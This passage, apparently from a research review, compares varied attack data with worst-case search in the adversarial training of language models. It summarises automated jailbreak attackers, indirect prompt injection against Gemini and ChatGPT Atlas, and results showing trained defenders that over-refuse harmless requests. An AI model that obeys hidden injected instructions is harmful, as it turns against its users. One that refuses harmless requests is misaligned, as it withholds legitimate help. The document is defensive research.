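A common remedy is to penalize the attacker for drifting away from an ordinary language model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal attacker writes prompts with probability

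$$p(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the ordinary model's distribution. If two prompts are equally likely under that model and earn 0.9 and 0.8, the better one is 2.7 times as common at $\beta=0.1$ and about 22,000 times as common at $\beta=0.01$. A strong penalty therefore preserves variety, but it also leaves the attacker writing more prompts that fail.

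*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* used GFlowNets, a training method that aims to match the whole distribution of attacks. In practice the attacker still has to discover the rarer attacks, and training does little to encourage further search once it has found easy ones. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, show sample prompts from a GFlowNet attacker that all seek private information about people. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, add that unreliable reward scores make the attacker collapse onto a narrow set of attacks faster. Their method compares prompts in pairs and masks noisy rewards.

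Another way to address the problem is to retrain the target, which changes the rewards. Suppose the target learns to refuse the prompt that earned 0.9, and its reward falls to 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal attacker then writes the other prompt about 1,100 times as often as the refused one.

### How much variety retraining preserves

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and reduced the attacker's reward for prompts that resembled its earlier successes. To measure the effect on the attacker, they removed the repeated training of the defender and judge, the similarity penalty, or both. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between prompts in wording and meaning. The last two columns show attack success rates on a weakly defended model and a better defended one.

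| Attacker's training | Diversity | Nemotron Nano 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Repeated training only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Without either component, the attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time. Repeated training alone restored most of the variety, while the penalty restored much less. The most repetitive attacker was the most successful on the weak model and the least successful on the strong one, although Tan and colleagues give its success rate on Llama as 2.8% in their text. A developer may learn little about other models from a repeated attack, even if it is very effective.

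Tan and colleagues studied only the attackers. They didn't train a defender on the prompts from each version, so their scores don't show how much robustness the additional variety provides.

### The same number of prompts from different attackers

Yun and colleagues did make that comparison. They trained several attackers with the same number of reward queries, collected 1,024 prompts from each, and fine-tuned four small chat models on refusals to each set. Their own method, Active Attacks, trains the target at regular intervals on the prompts found so far, then starts a new attacker. The last two columns of the table show how often two of the attackers succeeded against each fine-tuned version, averaged over the four models.

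| Source of the training prompts | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Pure reward maximizer | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Maximizer with a novelty bonus | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Models trained on GFlowNet prompts failed against 28.1% of the prompts from Active Attacks, while models trained on Active Attacks prompts withstood nearly all prompts from both methods. Over all six sources of test prompts, the average attack success rate was 18.5% after training on the pure maximizer's prompts, 17.1% with the novelty bonus, 9.0% with GFlowNet and 0.3% with Active Attacks. These averages understate the gaps, because prompts from two of the six sources almost never succeeded even against the original models.

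The advantage of Active Attacks most likely comes from the variety of its prompts, which covered six of eleven categories of harm on one of the models. A varied set stays difficult for longer during fine-tuning, because a model that has learned to refuse one kind of request may still comply with others. The amount of data was equal, and initial difficulty can't explain the advantage, because Active Attacks prompts succeeded somewhat less often than GFlowNet prompts on all four models before any fine-tuning.

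Attack prompts don't seem to need a close fit to the model being trained. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned nine models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on prompts found by attacking a different model with 1.5 billion. Attacks then succeeded between 0.7% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% to 43.9% after training on GFlowNet prompts.

Retraining the target added only about 6% to the training time. The final fine-tuning in this experiment used a fixed set of prompts, so repeatedly searching for new attacks must have helped the models by improving the coverage of their training data.

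The prompts in the paper's examples are mostly plain questions about different kinds of harm, so the result may be better evidence about covering topics than about covering ways to disguise a request. Some of the prompts look harmless, such as a question about treating tetanus. Training a model to refuse those could cause over-refusal, which the six general benchmarks that Yun and colleagues report don't measure.

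### Replacing learned attacks with stored ones

In CHASE, a method from Markasserithodi and colleagues, an attacker learns to disguise harmful requests by rewriting them, without having seen any jailbreak templates. The reward multiplies a score for getting past the refusal by a score for how fully the answer serves the original request, so a rewrite that loses the harmful purpose gets no reward. The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, then trains on the successful rewrites, first with reinforcement learning and then on its own best refusals mixed with ordinary conversations.

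The researchers repeated the defender's training with stored PAIR prompts in place of the learned attacks and changed nothing else. The table gives the average harm score over two sets of 100 requests. A refusal scores 0, and a specific, convincing harmful answer scores up to 1. AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutation.

| Test attack | Original model | Trained on stored PAIR prompts | Trained on learned attacks |
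|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All five | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Learned attacks lowered the overall score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for stored PAIR prompts. Only one defender had PAIR in its training data, so including PAIR makes the difference look smaller than it is on held-out attacks. Without PAIR, the reductions are about 51% and 9%.

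Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attack distribution causes the difference. The swap supports this, but the two distributions could differ in variety, difficulty and how well they fit the target. The learned attacks had all succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, the model that then trained on them. The stored prompts may have been easier for that model to resist or better suited to another one. Comparing prompts with equal success rates on Llama would have controlled for this.

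The learned attacks also may not have been especially varied. The attacker worked against a fixed target and got no reward for variety, and attackers tend to repeat themselves under those conditions. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that it converged on fictional and role-play framings, which they suggest many other attacks share. If they are right, the learned attacks helped by covering one widely used type of framing, and a developer might get a similar benefit from a stored collection of fictional framings. The stored PAIR prompts, however, barely helped against TAP, a closely related attack, so the defender may have learned something specific to those prompts.

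Training made the defender more robust but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality scored out of ten, from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities. The defender answered all of 100 ordinary requests but only 44.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Despite these refusals, human-written role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time. Only harm scores are reported for the swap experiment, so a difference in over-refusal could account for part of the gap between the two defenders.

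### Training both sides together

Liu and colleagues have one model play both attacker and defender, learning from every exchange. They treat the training as a zero-sum game and prove that if it reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. Because the defender can always refuse and receive a reward of zero, its reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to an unsafe answer with a negative reward, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium.

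In principle, this extends the min-max guarantee to all text without anyone having to define a perturbation set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and the rewards they use include terms that the theorem leaves out.

They compared this self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded 74.2% of the time before either training, 51.4% after fixed-attack training and 27.2% after self-play. The two trained versions answered almost the same share of harmless XSTest requests. When they added ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness, the gap on WildJailbreak narrowed, with success rates of 50.5% after fixed-attack training and 37.2% after self-play. On the human-written DAN jailbreaks, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.4% and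 10.6%.

Self-play changed the variety, strength and freshness of the attacks at the same time and used about 50% more training samples. The result is a reason to prefer an adaptive attacker to the fixed set in this experiment, but it doesn't show which property of the attacks made the difference.

### Several rounds of attack and defence

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, started with a stronger attacker and a stronger defender. The defender had already gone through a robust form of safety training, and the attacker began with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers on jailbreaks. In each round, the attacker analyzed its failed attacks, proposed new strategies and trained on the successful ones. The defender then trained on refusals to those successful attacks.

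After its first round of learning, the attacker succeeded on 73 of 100 test requests, with eight attempts at each. Training the defender cut this to 4. A second round of attacker learning raised it to 9, and more defender training lowered it to 7, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

The attacker's success rate against another robust model, which took no part in the training, rose from 39% at the start to 57% after one round and 60% after two, so the attacker had not simply become weaker. The defender must have learned to resist this attacker in particular, or the kinds of attack it uses most. Fictional and role-play attacks fell from about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round to less than 5% in the second, while technical language and hypothetical questions became more common.

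Held-out attacks are a better test of general robustness, but four of the five in the study rarely or never worked on the original defender. The fifth, an adaptive attack, succeeded 100% of the time at first, 96% after one round and 38% after two. Average accuracy on general tasks hardly changed, but scores for mathematics and instruction following fell by six or seven points, and one coding score rose by fourteen.

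The large improvement on the adaptive attack in the second round suggests that new attacks helped. But the second round also gave the defender more examples, and Wang and colleagues did not train a version on more first-round prompts instead. CHASE also lacks a comparison that adds data without updating the attacker. Its average harm score fell by 43.2% after one round, 66.1% after two and 76.0% after three.

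### Repeated attacks and model size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), from the research organization FAR.AI, studied many more rounds, mostly on text classifiers. The models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, the researchers used GCG to attack the current model, added 200 new examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

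Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round required more. Before adversarial training, size was not a reliable defence. On a spam-detection task, some larger models were easier to attack than much smaller ones.

Howe and colleagues also trained models on suffixes of random tokens, redrawn until one fooled the model or the budget ran out. This is close to the random-noise control, though it still selects for suffixes that succeed. When they attacked these models with GCG, the success rate on small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. So the strength of the search used in training matters for robustness to optimized suffixes.

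The protection depended on where the attack appeared. Models trained on attack suffixes kept some robustness when the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text, and larger models kept more. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning. Repeated worst-case search did not make up for the lack of training examples with attacks in that position.

Attackers also gained more from extra computation than defenders did. If the developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues. More recently, *Risk Under Pressure* found that the benefits of model size vary by type of attack, so a trend measured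 on suffixes may not hold for other jailbreaks.

### Automated attackers at AI companies

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the developers generated varied conversations, with many tools, histories and kinds of private data, then inserted thousands of attacks that an automated search had found to work on the model. They trained Gemini 2.5 to carry out the user's original request rather than the injected instructions.

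They then ran new attacks against the trained model. Beam search optimizes random-looking tokens, while TAP and actor-critic produce natural-language text. The adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
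| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, but the drop varied between tools in a way that the training data's coverage of tools can't fully explain. TAP's success fell by 46 points on the tool in the training data and by only five on the calendar tool, which looks like a gap in coverage. However, the success of actor-critic attacks fell more on the calendar tool.

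Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which the developers think made the natural-language attacks harder to stop. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of varied scenarios, strong attacks and the new model. It does show that old attacks can be a misleading test. Prompts optimized against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, where a new search succeeded 94.6% of the time in the worst case.

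OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. According to ITPro, OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning and keeps training new versions of the agent against it, prioritizing attacks on which the agent currently fails. This explicitly targets worst cases and updates them often, but each new failure may also add a kind of attack that the earlier data lacked. The description therefore gives no basis for crediting worst-case optimization over more varied data, or the reverse. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

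## How tests and refusal rates can change the answer

Most experiments that compare varied data with worst-case search rely on the attack success rate. That rate also depends on how readily a model refuses any request, how many requests the researchers tried, how they judged the answers and how much effort they put into each side of the comparison. These factors could explain many of the smaller published gaps, but not the largest ones.

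### Refusing more looks like robustness

A model can look robust simply because it refuses too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) checks for this with 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. It also includes 200 similarly worded unsafe questions to catch models that answer everything. With its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%.

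XSTest scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend so much on the setup. Hu and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B answered 66% of the questions, while Dékány and colleagues report 98% for the same model.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound risky, and three other models filtered out any that were still unsafe, leaving 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so most of the safer models were also less helpful. Cui and colleagues consider XSTest too easy for newer models, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, object that larger sets such as OR-Bench include ambiguous requests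 that some developers would want a model to refuse.

A fair comparison needs models that answer harmless requests equally often. Suppose attacks succeed 12% of the time against method A, which answers 45% of harmless requests, and 20% of the time against method B, which answers 90%. If method B randomly refused half of all requests and handled the rest as before, it would also answer 45% of harmless requests, and attacks would succeed only 10% of the time. Method B is therefore safer than method A at equal compliance, even when it uses a method as crude as random refusal to trade helpfulness for safety.

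Developers can match models more sensibly by training several versions of each method with different settings. Hu and colleagues varied the number of search steps and the weight on preserving ordinary behaviour. Their combined method, DAT, resisted inpainting better than search alone at every level of compliance they compared. However, they made this comparison only for inpainting, the attack whose generator resembles the source of DAT's training prompts.

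The coin toss also gives a rough check on the main result. The version trained on varied data alone answered 53.6% of XSTest questions, while DAT answered 46.4%. If that version also refused at random often enough to match DAT's answer rate, its any-attack rate would fall from 88% to about 76%, still far above DAT's 36%.

Over-refusal also probably doesn't explain the main result of Xhonneux and colleagues. Their search-trained Gemma model resisted GCG much better than the no-attack control and still answered all 40 harmless commands in their test.

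If one method resists more attacks than another and also refuses fewer harmless requests, the two can be compared without matching their refusal rates. On Llama 3 8B, the many-direction search of Chen and colleagues had a lower harm score than DAT on six of seven attacks and refused 19.5% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 27.4% for DAT. But Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts, so their model may refuse more harmless prompts on a different test.

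Models with the same average refusal rate can refuse very different requests. The defender that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained on learned attacks refused most harmless requests involving fiction but answered 96% of XSTest's privacy questions about public figures.

### What 40 requests can show

Many tests use only 40 or 100 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 7 of 40, the observed rate is 17.5%, but the rate on similar requests could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for an observed rate $p$ on $n$ requests, the Wilson interval, is

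$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

With $p=0.175$ and $n=40$, this is $(0.223\pm0.127)/1.096$, or about 9% to 32%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Beyer and colleagues use, is slightly wider.

The table applies the same formula to some of the comparisons that matter most to the question of data versus search. The last two rows come from tests with 100 requests, and the others come from tests with 40. DualAT trains separately on paraphrases and on perturbations found by search, while MixAT searches for perturbations around the paraphrases.

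| Comparison | Attack success rates | 95% intervals | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GCG: no-attack control and ten-step search | 67.5% and 17.5% | 52–80% and 9–32% | No |
| Gemma, GCG: ten-step and one-step search | 17.5% and 7.5% | 9–32% and 3–20% | Yes |
| Gemma, PAIR: original model and ten-step search | 27.5% and 12.5% | 16–43% and 5–26% | Yes |
| Zephyr, any attack: paraphrases without and with search | 77.5% and 12.5% | 62–88% and 5–26% | No |
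| Llama 3, PAIR: DualAT and MixAT | 25% and 2.5% | 14–40% and 0–13% | No |
| Llama 3, any attack: DualAT and MixAT | 37.5% and 25% | 24–53% and 14–40% | Yes |
| Llama 3, any attack: varied data only and DAT | 88% and 36% | 80–93% and 27–46% | No |
| Llama 3, inpainting: varied data only and DAT | 23% and 32% | 16–32% and 24–42% | Yes |

The evidence that search adds something to a fixed set of prompts therefore holds up well, at least on these models, but rankings of similar methods mostly don't. A difference can be real even when the intervals overlap slightly, but none of the differences in the "yes" rows would pass a standard test. Comparing results request by request could detect smaller gaps.

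Claims that data and search strengthen each other need more evidence because they combine several uncertain rates. On Llama 3, adding the separate gains from data and search predicts that PAIR will succeed 25% of the time against the combined method, MixAT. That prediction comes from three tests of 40 requests and has a margin of about 24 points either way, so the observed rate of 2.5% is just inside it. On the two larger Qwen models, the gaps between predicted and observed rates are 32.5 and 57.5 points, which are too large to attribute to sampling error.

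These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of requests, not for random variation in training or in the attack. That variation can be large, as Dékány and colleagues found when they repeated PAIR attacks on Zephyr. Xhonneux and colleagues also used the first 40 requests of a benchmark rather than a random sample. Even without these extra sources of error, reliably distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 requests per model.

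### What counts as a successful attack

The simplest way to score an attack is to count it as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrases, but this can be very misleading. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into less common languages and tried them on three models. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model that rated how harmful the answers were gave 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

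Their judge followed StrongREJECT, a scoring method that Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. With $s$ and $c$ for these ratings, and $r=1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the harm score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make a model less capable, so a yes-or-no score can count a useless answer as a successful jailbreak. A graded score also takes the answer's quality into account, so an answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625.

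Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer scores above 0.5, whereas Chen and colleagues and Markasserithodi and colleagues report average scores. A model that refuses half of all requests and gives fully harmful answers to the rest has the same average as a model whose answers all score 0.5. With Hu and colleagues' cut-off, the first model has a 50% attack success rate and the second has 0%.

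The scoring method could favour one kind of training over another. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that a model trained with DAT usually produced broken output when they forced it to begin complying. Keyword matching might count that output as a successful attack, while StrongREJECT would probably score it as nearly harmless.

Judge models also make mistakes. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 of them and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which answer was safer by up to 98%. This is a particular concern when testing models trained to open with a fixed apology, because a judge may overlook harmful content that follows it.

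Such mistakes matter more when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, an attack with 1,000 attempts per request will appear to succeed on 63% of requests even if it never works. Best-of-N never succeeded against Hu and colleagues' search-trained Llama model in a test with this many attempts. Their judge therefore evidently makes few such errors on plain refusals, but it could make more on confused or partial answers.

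The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a rewriting attack led another attack, DeepInception, by 32 points. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

### Chat format

A chat model normally receives each request inside a template that marks where the user's message begins and ends. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier researchers had used this template when testing safety but not when testing usefulness. A model that refuses almost everything in chat can still do well on a usefulness test, because the questions lack the template that triggers its refusals. Some usefulness tests can't detect refusals at all, since they only compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.

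Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on a general knowledge exam, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%, but with the template it answered fewer than half of a set of harmless commands. Anyone who saw only the exam score would conclude that R2D2's compute-intensive search had not made it less useful.

The test setup also affects how often attacks succeed. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt, depending on details such as the template and numerical precision, and was 47% without one. Differences in setup between two papers can therefore change the success rate more than the training method does.

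### Unequal training budgets

The methods being compared often get different amounts of training. Counting repeats, R2D2 trained on about 64,000 harmful examples, while Xhonneux and colleagues' two methods used roughly 6,000 and 23,000. R2D2 still resisted PAIR less well than their Zephyr model did, so a lack of training examples can't explain its weaker result. Unequal training is a more serious problem when the method that performed better also trained on more examples.

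Hu and colleagues tuned their settings on search alone and then reused them for DAT, which if anything put DAT at a disadvantage. But DAT had 1,600 generated prompts, sixteen for each of 100 harmful behaviours. With one prompt per behaviour and the same amount of training, a model would see each prompt sixteen times as often and could overfit to its wording. A control with 1,600 different but plainly worded requests would show whether the new prompt styles matter or only the larger number of prompts.

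Comparing methods at the same number of weight updates also leaves out the computation needed to prepare the data. Hu and colleagues had to run 100,000 candidate prompts on the model and score the answers to choose the prompts for DAT. That computation could have gone toward a longer search or more tuning. Xhonneux and colleagues expect that better settings alone would considerably improve their method's balance of robustness and usefulness, so one method's small lead may reflect only more careful tuning.

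### Attacks designed for the defence

In 2025 and 2026, researchers often found that defences that resisted ready-made attacks failed much more often against attacks adapted to them. For example, stored PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, never succeeded against Markasserithodi and colleagues' defender. When PAIR generated new prompts against the defender for requests from the same benchmark, the defender refused only 11% of the time and the average harm score was 0.565. Different judges scored the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

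Fixed tests may favour varied data for two reasons. First, they consist of known kinds of attack, and a developer who collects varied prompts will probably include many of the same kinds. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust simply because its training and test prompts have similar patterns. An adaptive attacker would look for a kind of prompt that the developer left out. Second, fixed tests tend to contain prompts made for other models, so they may miss weaknesses specific to the new model, which searching for attacks during training is best suited to fix.

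Some tests instead favour models trained by search. Both GCG and embedding-space training follow the model's gradients, so GCG may fail because training has made those gradients uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for this by attacking their models' embeddings with no limit on the size of the change. The attack broke every model, so the gradients were still usable and masking is a less likely explanation for their results.

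### Model size

Most of the models in these experiments have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and the companies' leading models are probably much larger. The effect of size on the comparison is hard to predict. Wei and colleagues expect larger models to understand more kinds of disguise, which would make coverage more important, but Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become robust, which could make search more worthwhile. A controlled comparison of data and search on a much larger model would help settle this but would be expensive.
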